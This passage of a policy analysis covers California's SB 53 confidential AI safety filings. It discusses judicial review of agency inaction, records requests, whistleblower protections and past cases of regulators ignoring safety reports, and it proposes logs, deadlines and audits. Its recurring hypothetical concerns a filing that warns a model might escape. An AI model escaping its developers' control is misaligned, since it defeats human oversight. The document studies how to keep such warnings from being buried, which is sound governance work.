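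*Heckler* concerned federal agencies. The law on reviewing their inaction is still unsettled in places because the Supreme Court has never set out complete rules, according to *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment. In California, a court can issue a *writ of mandate* to make an official perform a clear legal duty or to correct an abuse of discretion, but California judges are almost as reluctant to intervene as federal judges.

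In *Schwartz v. Poizner* (2010), a policyholder named Rick Schwartz sued California's Insurance Commissioner to make him recover some of Schwartz's premiums. The commissioner had settled with a group of insurers accused of mishandling disability claims. They paid an $8 million penalty and agreed to reconsider claims they had denied, but Schwartz had never made a claim. State law said the commissioner "shall require" insurers to comply fully with the insurance code, but the California Court of Appeal held that he could still choose which remedies to pursue, if any. He didn't have to give a formal explanation or publish what he had found.

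Schwartz also asked for evidence about how the commissioner had reached his decision. The court refused because it presumed that officials do their duty, and Schwartz had alleged no specific facts to the contrary. That would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing over a buried report, because the specific facts they would need to get the agency's records might be only in those records.

An agency that does nothing is more vulnerable in court than one that does too little. In *Aids Healthcare Foundation v. Los Angeles County Department of Public Health* (California Court of Appeal, 2011), a nonprofit sued to make the county's health officer require condoms in pornographic films. He had acknowledged an epidemic among performers, with 2,847 infections diagnosed in 1,884 people over about four years, and the law required him to take whatever measures were reasonably necessary. The court said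 it could make an official exercise discretion but could not choose the measure. The nonprofit lost because the county had already taken some steps, such as working with the state's workplace safety agency, even though the nonprofit called them "just talk."

Under this reasoning, a judge might order Cal OES to open an incident report it had left unread, because SB 53 requires the agency to review those reports. But an official could obey the order by reading the report and doing nothing more. The hypothetical filing is an internal-use summary, which Cal OES has no express duty to review, so a judge would have even less to enforce, and a single phone call to the developer might be enough for the agency to win.

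Suing for money would be difficult too. California law generally protects public bodies from liability for failing to enforce a law. But they can be liable for breaking a mandatory duty meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. If Cal OES left an incident report unread, someone could try that argument, but only after being hurt.

### What a journalist could ask for

Cal OES would refuse a request for the hypothetical filing, but the refusal might be informative because the agency would have to name the exemption. If it cited the exemption for internal-use reports, it would imply that it had such a report. It could avoid this by replying that any such records would be exempt if they existed.

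A journalist might learn more by asking for records that SB 53 doesn't exempt:

- **The developer's schedule.** A large developer that doesn't want to file every three months must tell Cal OES in writing what schedule it will follow. That letter isn't a risk assessment, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it.
- **A log of filings.** Comparing the log with the schedule would show whether a summary was late or missing.
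- **The agency's procedures.** In August 2026 Cal OES was still working out how to respond to reports. Its instructions to staff might show whether anyone has to reply to an internal-use summary.
- **Letters and emails to the developer.** The agency could still redact exempt passages.
- **Calendars.** A request for one official's meetings with one developer in the month after a filing would be much narrower than the one that failed in the California Supreme Court's *Times Mirror Co. v. Superior Court* (1991).
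- **Officials' financial disclosures.** Many California officials must publicly list their investments and gifts, which could reveal a tie to a developer.

None of these records would show whether an unanswered summary was alarming or routine.

Cal OES may well resist such requests, as the White House did over its review framework and the European Commission did over X's risk report. A California requester who sued and won could usually recover legal fees.

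Reporters can also receive leaks. The First Amendment generally lets them publish a document of public importance that a source gave them, even if the source broke the law. California courts won't hold a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source, but the source has much less legal protection than the reporter.

### Employees of a developer

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish a *covered employee*, meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents," for certain disclosures. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell:

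- the Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

Cal OES, the Legislature and the press are not on the list. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that it's unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means California's or the nation's. The term probably means California's, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to report to the state Legislature about these disclosures.

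An employee who thought Cal OES had ignored the hypothetical filing could take the same warning to the Attorney General, who doesn't answer to the Governor. But the employee might not know that the agency had failed to respond. Large developers must let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on what the company has done. Nobody has to tell them what the state has done, so perhaps only the staff who write to Cal OES would notice that it hadn't replied.

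The Attorney General might not be able to do much with the warning either. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't break the law. But a second office would at least know about the danger, and SB 53 allows the Attorney General to pass employees' reports to the Legislature.

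LawAI considers the law a large improvement but finds several weaknesses. The definition of covered employees is unclear and could include most of a company's security staff or only part of its safety team. The danger must also reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so an employee who expected a model to kill 49 people might not be protected. Employees who aren't sure how bad the harm would be may stay silent.

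SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but they were removed, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made to address opposition. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either, or disclosures made to them. So the three safety employees whom OpenAI fired for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators would have trouble relying on SB 53, even if they were covered employees.

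A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The employee can ask a judge for temporary protection during the case and recover legal fees after winning. State fines for retaliation are small, at up to $10,000 per violation.

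From January 2027, the Attorney General must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report, without names, on the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. Legislators could compare it with Cal OES's yearly report. If several employees had warned of dangers while Cal OES reported no incidents, legislators would have a reason to ask what the agency's other filings contained.

### The older whistleblower law

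Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects all employees, not just those who work on safety, from retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of law to any government agency, including Cal OES. It also protects them if they testify about it before a public body that is holding a hearing or investigation. OpenAI could not lawfully have punished an engineer for telling the Assembly's committees in August 2026 about a suspected violation of SB 53.

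But Section 1102.5 doesn't protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 protects reports of some such dangers, though not reports to legislators. In the hypothetical case, the developer may have broken no law, so an employee who described the danger at a legislative hearing might have no protection under either statute. The same employee would be protected for telling the Attorney General.

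Section 1102.5 also has an exception that lets employers enforce their rules on trade secrets. A 2016 federal law partly makes up for this by protecting people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

### Officials inside the agency

An official at Cal OES would be better placed than the developer's staff to know that the agency had ignored a report. SB 53 doesn't protect officials, but the California Whistleblower Protection Act does. It covers state employees who in good faith disclose illegal conduct, gross misconduct or incompetence by a state agency. It also covers disclosures about conditions that may significantly threaten public safety, if the employee is trying to get them fixed. Deliberately shelving the hypothetical filing could well qualify on either ground.

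The act doesn't authorize anyone to reveal information that another law makes confidential, so an official who gave the filing to a newspaper would take a serious risk. The official could safely go to the State Auditor, who can read confidential records and must protect the official's identity. But if only two people at the agency needed to know about the filing, their supervisor could easily guess which of them had complained.

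Such a disclosure can put an employee's career at risk. Cindy Ossias was the state lawyer whose leak led to Chuck Quackenbush's resignation as Insurance Commissioner. Her department put her on leave, and the State Bar investigated her but decided not to discipline her.

Federal employees have somewhat more freedom to speak to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in favor of Robert MacLean, an air marshal who told a reporter that the government was canceling protection on some overnight flights. Agency regulations barred the disclosure, but the Court held that only a statute or a classification order could remove his whistleblower protection. The Trade Secrets Act is a statute, so an official who leaked a developer's secrets would face more legal risk than one who revealed only that the agency had ignored a warning. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify for the White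 House's review framework, and its staff have narrower protections, which generally cover only disclosures made through official channels.

### Protections elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in some ways. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. LawAI notes that the danger can be to just one person. Employees have to try to warn their employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent.

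The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect developers' employees and contractors nationwide when they report a violation of federal law, a security flaw, or a company's failure to respond properly to a serious danger. They could report to regulators or to any member of Congress, which would remove the doubt about whether a member counts as a federal authority under SB 53.

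| | Covers contractors | Covers legal but dangerous conduct | Covers telling legislators | Covers telling the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Not listed | No |
| California's Section 1102.5 | No | No | Yes, in a hearing or investigation | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proposed federal act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
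| EU directive | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU law | Not as a separate channel | Sometimes |

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. From August 2026, the AI Act extends that protection to people who report violations of the act. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks, so a developer that ignored a serious danger would often be violating it. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, lets people report anonymously and exchange messages with officials.

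Under the directive, national authorities generally have three months, or six in justified cases, to tell a whistleblower what they have done. If they take no appropriate action in that time, the whistleblower can go public and keep the directive's protection. The whistleblower can also go public immediately if there is good reason to believe that an authority may be colluding with the company. People who report to EU bodies such as the AI Office are protected too, but it's less clear that the same deadlines bind those bodies.

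Officials at the AI Office come under the EU's staff rules instead. They must report serious wrongdoing to their superiors or the EU's anti-fraud office. If they have done so and allowed reasonable time for a response, they can take the matter to the president of the European Parliament or to the Ombudsman without being punished. The rules don't give them the same protection for going to a journalist.

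## Have other regulators sat on confidential safety reports?

The laws on AI safety filings are too new to have much of a record, but American companies have warned other agencies about their own products for decades. Between 2019 and 2021, outsiders discovered three cases in which a federal agency had kept such warnings from the public, sometimes while doing little about them. None of the cases shows officials colluding with a company. Short staffing and caution about the law explain more of what happened, although the companies benefited from the secrecy.

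| | Toxic chemicals | A baby sleeper | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Why the public couldn't see the warnings | The agency stopped posting them | A law restricts what the agency can say about a named product | The agency let companies report outside its public database |
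| What the agency held | More than 3,300 notices | Reports of 17 deaths by February 2018 | About six million reports |
| How long the silence lasted | Three years | Nearly 14 months after officials became alarmed | About 20 years |
| How outsiders found out | Two employees talked to a reporter | The agency released data by mistake | Reporters noticed passing references in public records |

### Toxic chemicals

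The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals to tell the EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses "a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment." The agency interprets this as within 30 days. These warnings are called 8(e) reports, after the section of the act that requires them. According to EPA (2022), they range from short memos to full laboratory studies, and some contain only preliminary data.

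The act lets companies claim that parts of a report are confidential business information, whereas SB 53 makes AI safety filings secret as a class. The U.S. Code mostly excludes health and safety studies of chemicals on the market from that protection, but for decades companies still used such claims to remove even the chemical's name. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) reports that in 2010 the EPA said it would start checking the claims and publish the names if it found no good reason for secrecy. The chemical industry objected that this violated its intellectual property rights.

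The EPA posted 481 of the reports on ChemView, its public website, in 2017 and another 569 in 2018. Between January 2019 and November 2021 it posted only one, while companies sent it at least 1,240 more, about dangers including cancer and brain damage. The number companies sent was probably higher, because EPA (2022) later published more than 3,300 notices from 2019 to 2021, though that figure may include follow-up documents.

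An agency can act on a report without putting it online, but two EPA scientists told The Intercept that their colleagues weren't using the reports either. The scientists spoke anonymously because they feared retribution. The EPA had entered the reports only in an internal database that was hard to search, so staff assessing a chemical could easily miss a warning about it. One of the scientists said the reports were going into "a black hole." The agency denied this, saying that staff promptly reviewed every report and routinely used them in assessments, but it conceded that parts of the database could be cumbersome.

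An older case supports the scientists' account. Between 2006 and 2013, DuPont sent the EPA 16 reports about GenX, which the company had introduced to replace a chemical linked to cancer. GenX caused many of the same health problems in laboratory animals. When The Intercept wrote about the reports in 2016, the EPA had not announced them or acted to protect the public. In October 2021, the agency published assessments that found GenX to be very toxic, relying largely on what DuPont had sent years earlier. By then, GenX had reached the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

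DuPont's reports were public on ChemView, so secrecy doesn't explain that delay. A reporter found them there and asked why the EPA hadn't responded, but the agency still took another five years to publish its assessments.

The Intercept published its article on the missing reports on November 1, 2021. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, then used FOIA to request the reports and any records of who had decided to stop posting them, and why. The EPA replied that it would need far longer than the 20 working days the law allows. PEER sued on January 4, 2022. Its complaint, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), asked a judge to order the EPA to release the records. Three weeks later the EPA began posting the reports again. PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety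 Warnings* (2022) credits the lawsuit, and the timing suggests that it helped, although the agency had already promised to resume posting when it had the resources.

The EPA now aims to publish new reports within a week, but that doesn't mean its staff have read them. In October 2025, the agency announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 reports awaiting review and routing to the right offices (EPA, 2025). Staff marked 920 of them as high interest. The backlog had been growing for four years, so for much of that time the public could read warnings that the agency had not yet assessed.

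Soon afterward, the EPA asked for permission to keep collecting the reports and wrote in its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* that it reviews all of them shortly after they arrive. That may be true now, but it can't have been true of the backlog. If Cal OES gave a similar assurance about AI safety filings, outsiders would need other evidence to know whether it was true.

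The evidence points mainly to a lack of resources. The EPA says that one employee, who retired in December 2018, did most of the posting by hand, and that colleagues who might have taken over were busy with another project to publish information about new chemicals. It estimates that handling the reports takes 3,963 staff hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. It also told reporters that the law didn't require it to keep the website current, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Stops Posting ‘Critically Important’ Chemical Risk Data* (2021).

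But the shortage was partly due to the EPA's priorities. In 2019 the agency moved some of the people who had been entering the reports to work on an online tool that lets chemical companies follow their products through the approval process. Staff called it the "pizza tracker." The agency acknowledged prioritizing the tool but denied taking money from the reports specifically to pay for it.

Eve Gartner, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, suspected that chemical companies had lobbied the EPA to stop posting the reports. The companies had a motive, since a chemical is harder to sell when people know it may cause cancer, but neither The Intercept nor PEER produced a record of such a request. Legal caution is the least likely explanation, because the EPA had made these reports public for decades.

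### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it learns that one of its products may have a dangerous defect or create an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the commission can tell the public.

Under the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, the commission usually has to give a company 15 days' notice before releasing information that would identify it. The commission must take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair, and the company can go to court to stop it. A company's own report about a hazard gets extra protection. The commission generally can't release it unless one of four things has happened:

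- the commission has filed a formal complaint about the product;
- the commission has accepted a settlement;
- the company has agreed to the release;
- the commission has published a finding that public health and safety requires disclosure on shorter notice.

The law firm Hunton says Section 6(b) is meant to encourage companies to share safety information without fearing a public backlash. Supporters of confidential AI filings make much the same argument.

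Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play in October 2009. The sleeper held a baby at a 30-degree angle, and the company marketed it for overnight sleep, although pediatricians recommended a flat surface. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a staff report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, found that both Fisher-Price and the Consumer Product Safety Commission knew of injuries and deaths as early as 2012. The report drew on interviews with officials and thousands of company documents. By February 16, 2018, the commission had counted 17 deaths. One official wrote to a colleague that when the commissioners saw the figures, "they are going to flip." Fisher-Price counted 14 deaths and denied that the sleeper had caused any of them.

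The commission responded to these reports by demanding a full account from Fisher-Price, and met with the company in April 2018. Fisher-Price brought an analysis by a consultant, who concluded that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib. Officials rejected the comparison, partly because it relied on sales figures and so missed many of the secondhand cribs families were using. The commission then hired a researcher, Erin Mannen, to test whether sleeping at an angle made babies more likely to roll over and suffocate.

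Parents didn't know any of this. On May 31, 2018, the commission warned that babies had died in inclined sleepers and urged parents to use the restraints, but it didn't name the Rock 'n Play or its maker, Fisher-Price, which kept selling it. The company's head of product safety later told House investigators that the commission had asked no further questions for many months.

The deaths became widely known because of a clerical error. In early 2019 *Consumer Reports* asked the commission for data on injuries, and staff sent it without removing the names of products and manufacturers. The magazine refused the commission's request to destroy the data. Its reporters linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and contacted the commission for comment on April 1. The same day, the commission told Fisher-Price that it was about to issue a public warning and, citing the danger to infants, gave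 the company 24 hours to respond instead of 15 days.

The warning came out on April 5, and a week later Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million sleepers. The commission cited more than 30 deaths in its announcement, and later counts passed 50.

The CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Regarding the 2019 Clearinghouse Data Breach* (2020) found no evidence that an employee had leaked the data on purpose, as some people suspected, or that staff had colluded with the magazine. It attributed the breach to "mismanagement and incompetence." Staff had sent protected information to 556 recipients since 2010.

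House investigators concluded that without the mistake the Rock 'n Play might still have been on sale in 2021, but that may overstate the mistake's importance. The commission's head of compliance, Robert Kaye, gave two other reasons for acting in April 2019: new reports of deaths and early results from Mannen's study. Her final report that September found that none of the inclined sleepers she tested were safe for sleep, so the commission might well have acted by then anyway. Still, it had not been planning a recall, and even a few months' delay would have left babies sleeping in the product.

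The commission has since approved stricter rules for infant sleep products, as Consumer Reports (2021) told Congress, and a 2022 law banned inclined sleepers, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2022). House investigators also recommended repealing Section 6(b), but it is still in the U.S. Code. CPSC now sends every request for such data through its FOIA office, which checks twice before releasing a company's name. If another product proved deadly, Section 6(b) would still keep officials quiet, and a similar mistake would be less likely to expose their silence.

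Legal caution is the best explanation for the commission's silence. David Friedman, a former head of the federal road safety agency, told *Consumer Reports* that his agency could push for the recall of millions of deadly airbags because it was free to share what it knew. The commission didn't have that freedom, and it couldn't order a recall by itself. If Fisher-Price had refused, officials would have had to go through a lengthy administrative case or persuade a federal judge that the danger was imminent, so they had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

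However, the commission could lawfully have published a finding in 2018 that public safety required disclosure. At that point officials had no study showing that the design was to blame, and Fisher-Price might have sued. But 17 deaths would have been a serious argument for such a finding, and in April 2019, when a magazine was about to publish the story, the commission did invoke public safety to shorten the notice period.

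There is some evidence that the commission was too friendly to business. In December 2019, Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee accused it of "inappropriate deference to industry," according to Product Safety Letter's *Senate Report Recommends CPSC Take Three Steps to Improve Recalls* (2019). Their report mainly targeted Republican commissioners, so it had a partisan side. The staff, at least, don't appear to have colluded with Fisher-Price. The internal records show that the deaths alarmed them and that they challenged the company's analysis. When the company offered to send existing owners a new warning label, they insisted on a remedy that included refunds.

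Section 6 doesn't let the commission withhold information from congressional committees, so Congress could have asked about the sleeper at any time. The House committee opened its investigation in August 2019, after the press had reported the deaths and Fisher-Price had recalled the product.

### Medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The agency publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE, which doctors and engineers search for signs that a device is dangerous.

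No statute required secrecy in this case. Around 20 years before the story broke, the FDA started a program called *alternative summary reporting*, which let manufacturers of certain devices send a spreadsheet of injuries and malfunctions every three, six or twelve months. Those incidents did not appear individually in MAUDE. Companies still had to report deaths there, but a separate exemption let some describe hundreds of deaths in a single filing.

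In KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who proposed the program, explained its purpose. About 15 reviewers were getting thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical, and reading them one at a time was "mind-numbing." A spreadsheet would make it easier to notice a new problem or a sudden rise in an old one. At first, only a few devices were exempted, and the FDA published the list. Kessler was surprised to learn that the list was no longer public.

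By June 2019 the FDA had granted 108 exemptions and received more than six million reports under them, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. KFF Health News puts the number of reports the agency eventually released at 5.7 million.

The effect was especially large for surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. If one fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. In 2016, companies publicly reported 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions and sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the hidden database, so the public could see fewer than one in 100 reports.

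Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw a stapler lock up while he was helping to remove an appendix. He searched MAUDE and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. If the FDA had published no data at all, Kwazneski would at least have known he was missing something. MAUDE looked complete, so it made staplers seem safer than they were.

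The program was nearly secret. Robert Califf, who led the FDA until 2017, said he had "never heard anything about it." A nonprofit that advises hospitals on device safety couldn't find anyone among its leading experts who knew of it. But an FDA official, S. Lori Brown, had mentioned it in a medical journal in 2004. Her article put the number of stapler reports in the program's first 28 months at more than 5,100 and called the deaths in the public data a reason for concern.

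It's harder to say whether the FDA ignored the hidden reports. The agency said the program covered well-known problems and helped it review reports efficiently and act when necessary. But it began a review of stapler safety only after the KFF Health News story in March 2019, and it tightened oversight of the devices in October 2021. The reports had been arriving for nearly two decades, and Brown had drawn attention to them 15 years earlier. The FDA probably had enough evidence to start that review much sooner.

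The reporters found the program by searching public records for passing mentions of exemptions, then questioning the FDA for months until it confirmed them. They also filed FOIA requests, and the agency estimated that one would take 22 months. Separately, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had shown in late 2018 that breast implant manufacturers used summary reports to keep thousands of apparent injuries out of public view. After further disclosures by the FDA, the total passed 350,000.

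The FDA had already revoked most of the exemptions in 2017. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory professionals, the agency maintained that almost all the summary data since then was in MAUDE. But it still accepted more than 190,000 injury reports under the old program in the first nine months of 2018. KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* describes the agency's 2019 announcement that it would close the program and open the past records. It did both that June.

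The change also shows how much the exemptions had distorted the public record. Medtronic publicly reported 1,000 injuries and malfunctions involving surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended. Anyone who didn't know about the exemption might have concluded that the staples had become far more dangerous.

The FDA created the program to save its staff time, so a lack of resources is again the main explanation. But this case comes closer to collusion than the other two, because the FDA and the companies worked out the arrangement together and both gained from it. Officials had less to read, and companies had less bad publicity. Christine Posin, a consultant to device companies, said that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports when comparing products. There is no evidence, however, that anyone at the FDA meant to ignore an alarming report.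 Kessler described the program openly, and its original purpose was to help reviewers notice danger sooner.

### The cases nobody has found

These three cases show that an agency can hold alarming reports for years while the public knows little or nothing about them, but not how often this happens. Outsiders know about them because somebody talked, made a mistake or spent months searching records, and we can't tell from three cases what share of all such cases outsiders eventually discover. The total would be about six if they discover half, and about 300 if they discover one in 100.

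The known cases may also mislead us about why regulators fail to act on reports. A backlog of thousands of reports involves many employees and leaves plenty of records, so someone is likely to notice it eventually. Two people who agree to ignore a single report leave much less evidence. Collusion could therefore be more common among hidden cases than among known ones, and the lack of a proven example here is only weak evidence that it's rare.

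Selection can also make regulators look worse than they are. Journalists seldom write about an agency that reads its reports promptly. These three cases attracted attention because something had gone wrong, and none was discovered by examining a random sample of reports. An investigator would need such a sample, including many reports that nobody had complained about, to estimate how often agencies ignore warnings.

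AI safety filings also differ from these reports in ways that make neglect harder to excuse but easier to hide. The most obvious difference is volume. The FDA received 481,000 summary reports in 2017, and the EPA expects about 552 chemical warnings a year from around 35 companies. A state might get only a couple of dozen internal-use summaries a year. An agency couldn't plausibly claim it was too busy to open them, though it might have no one able to judge what they meant.

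The consumer commission's inspector general found that hundreds of unauthorized employees could open a shared drive containing protected information. California's need-to-know rule is much more secure, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice an ignored warning or release it by accident.

People outside the government also had evidence of their own about the chemicals, sleepers and staplers, which they may not have about an unreleased AI model. Kwazneski saw the stapler jam, parents knew how their babies had died, and scientists could test the water in North Carolina.

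Reformers can borrow only so much from these cases, because AI filings are more dangerous to publish. The FDA could release millions of reports at once because knowing that a surgical stapler jams doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. Publishing AI filings also would not guarantee that officials read them, as the EPA's backlog showed.

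## How could inaction be made visible without publishing the reports?

A state could show the public how officials handled AI safety filings without releasing the filings. For example, it could log each filing and the agency's response, or give copies to a second office. Governments already use methods like these for other confidential information. California is considering changes to its AI safety law, but the main proposals would do more to expand what developers report than to show how officials respond.

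### A public log

The US Department of Health and Human Services keeps a public log of medical record breaches. Hospitals and insurers must report any breach that affects 500 or more people. The department posts the organization's name, the date of the report, the number of people and the type of breach, and it lists open investigations separately. Readers can follow a case without seeing anyone's medical records.

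Cal OES could publish similar facts about AI filings. Its entry for the hypothetical filing might look like this:

| Number | Type of filing | Received | Opened | Agency contacted developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-014 | Internal-use summary, Developer C | March 8, 2027 | March 10 | No | Closed, no action |

Anyone could see that an official had opened the summary and closed the file without asking the developer anything. But routine summaries would have similar entries, so readers couldn't tell that this one contained a warning. In the earlier example of an official deciding whether to bury a report, outsiders would now almost certainly learn of the inaction but would still have only a 10% chance of learning about the warning, so the official would just break even.

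The log would be more useful if the model later escaped, because officials couldn't deny having received a summary in March and legislators would know which file to subpoena.

With only a few dozen filings a year, a log would cost very little. Publishing the date of an incident report could help attackers, so Cal OES could delay those entries for 90 days. The dates of routine summaries reveal little, but a sudden series of contacts with one developer might interest a foreign spy. Publishing the whole log three months late would reduce that risk.

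Officials who wanted to hide a filing could leave it out of the log. If the portal numbered filings automatically, readers would notice a missing number. They would also notice if a large developer's quarterly summary never appeared. It would be harder to catch a developer that sent a bland summary and gave the real warning by telephone. Officials could also mark a filing "under review" indefinitely. Even the health department moves cases off its list of open investigations after two years, whether or not it has finished investigating.

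### A deadline for an answer

A deadline would stop officials from reviewing a filing forever. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, may recommend that the Department of Transportation make changes. The department has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons if it refuses. The board publishes the reply and can label it unacceptable, but it can't force the department to make the changes.

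England and Wales have a similar rule for coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths. A coroner who thinks more people could die in the same way must write to whoever could prevent those deaths, and the recipient has 56 days to say what it will do.

California could require Cal OES to record within 30 days what it had done about each filing, why, and which official was responsible. In the hypothetical case, this would remind an official who had been too busy to respond, and an official who wanted to ignore the report would have to invent a reason for ignoring a model that might escape, and sign it. A firm deadline would also give a court a clear duty to enforce, though a judge could probably only order Cal OES to answer and couldn't require the answer to be good.

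The agency's reasons might repeat the most dangerous parts of the filing, so Cal OES could keep the reasons confidential and publish only the date and the outcome, such as "questioned developer" or "no action." The larger problem is that specialists might spend their time answering routine filings when they should be studying a serious one. Routine summaries might therefore need a longer deadline.

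A colluding official could write "reviewed, no further action needed" in reply to every report. The transportation board can object to an empty reply because it wrote the recommendation and wants the department to follow it. A developer that benefits from inaction won't object, so somebody else would have to read the replies.

### A second reader

Federal law requires the President to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. The director of national intelligence must also tell them about significant failures. The committees don't have to ask first, so they can learn about secrets they didn't suspect. SB 53, by contrast, lets Cal OES decide whether to tell the Legislature about an incident.

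A similar rule in California could require Cal OES to tell a committee about every alarming filing and every missed deadline, but Cal OES would decide which filings were alarming. Having the portal automatically copy every filing to a second office would be safer.

The second reader needs to be able to consult experts. In 2003 the White House briefed a few members of Congress on a program that let the National Security Agency monitor some Americans' international communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't properly evaluate the program because he wasn't allowed to consult his staff. The public learned of the program from *The New York Times* more than two years later.

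A second reader can also reveal that a document is being withheld without revealing what it contains. In August 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, judged it credible and urgent. The law gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees, but he held it back after consulting the Justice Department. On September 9 Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed, without describing it, and they had it by September 25.

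Trump fired Atkinson the following April, so a second reader also needs protection from the people it might embarrass. California's State Auditor is better protected than Atkinson was, because the Governor can't remove the auditor. The auditor usually audits only when legislators request it or a law requires it, so a new law could require a yearly check of Cal OES's AI filings.

The auditor wouldn't need to read everything. If the state received 24 summaries a year and the auditor chose three at random, an official who had buried one would face a 12.5% chance that the auditor would read it. That would be enough to deter the official in the earlier example, for whom a 10% risk was sufficient, provided the auditor recognized the warning and reported the agency's failure. The main cost would be hiring people who could recognize such warnings, since the state would have to compete with developers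 for them.

Every extra copy of the filings gives hackers another target and adds people who could leak them. The auditor could instead read the filings on a secure computer at Cal OES, and check them against the portal's numbered list to confirm that nobody had removed any beforehand.

This design could still fail if the same politicians controlled both offices, or if each office assumed the other was dealing with the danger. Requiring the auditor to publish how many filings the agency should have acted on, without identifying them, would make that less likely.

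### Secrecy that expires

SB 53's public-records exemption never ends, but other secrecy rules have time limits. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, many of companies' confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies an extension. Federal officials who classify a document must set a date or event for its release, and most classified records of historical value become public after 25 years unless an exception applies.

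Those periods are too long for AI, since a model may be obsolete within a year. Computer security researchers use shorter ones. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, usually gives a software maker 90 days to fix one. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the details.

California could make AI filings public after a year unless someone showed in writing that a particular passage was still dangerous. In March 2028, officials would have to release the hypothetical filing or explain why not. That would be too late to prevent an escape in 2027, but an official tempted to ignore the filing would know that the public might read it in a year, perhaps while the official still worked there.

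Some passages, such as a model's instructions for making a biological weapon, would still be dangerous after the developer had retired the model. The state could renew secrecy for those passages and release the rest. Checking a few dozen summaries line by line every year would take time, but much less than checking the millions of reports that medical device manufacturers file.

Officials could also renew everything automatically. A 1992 law required the government to release its records on President John F. Kennedy's assassination by October 2017, unless the president certified that they still had to be secret. Presidents Trump and Biden both granted extensions, and some of the records stayed secret until 2025. A judge or the State Auditor would be a better choice to approve renewals than Cal OES, which might be protecting itself.

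### Safety information that can't be a trade secret

Some laws stop companies from treating information about danger as a commercial secret. The Toxic Substances Control Act does this for most health and safety studies, though a company can still hide how it makes a chemical. The Clean Air Act lets companies protect trade secrets, except for data on what they emit.

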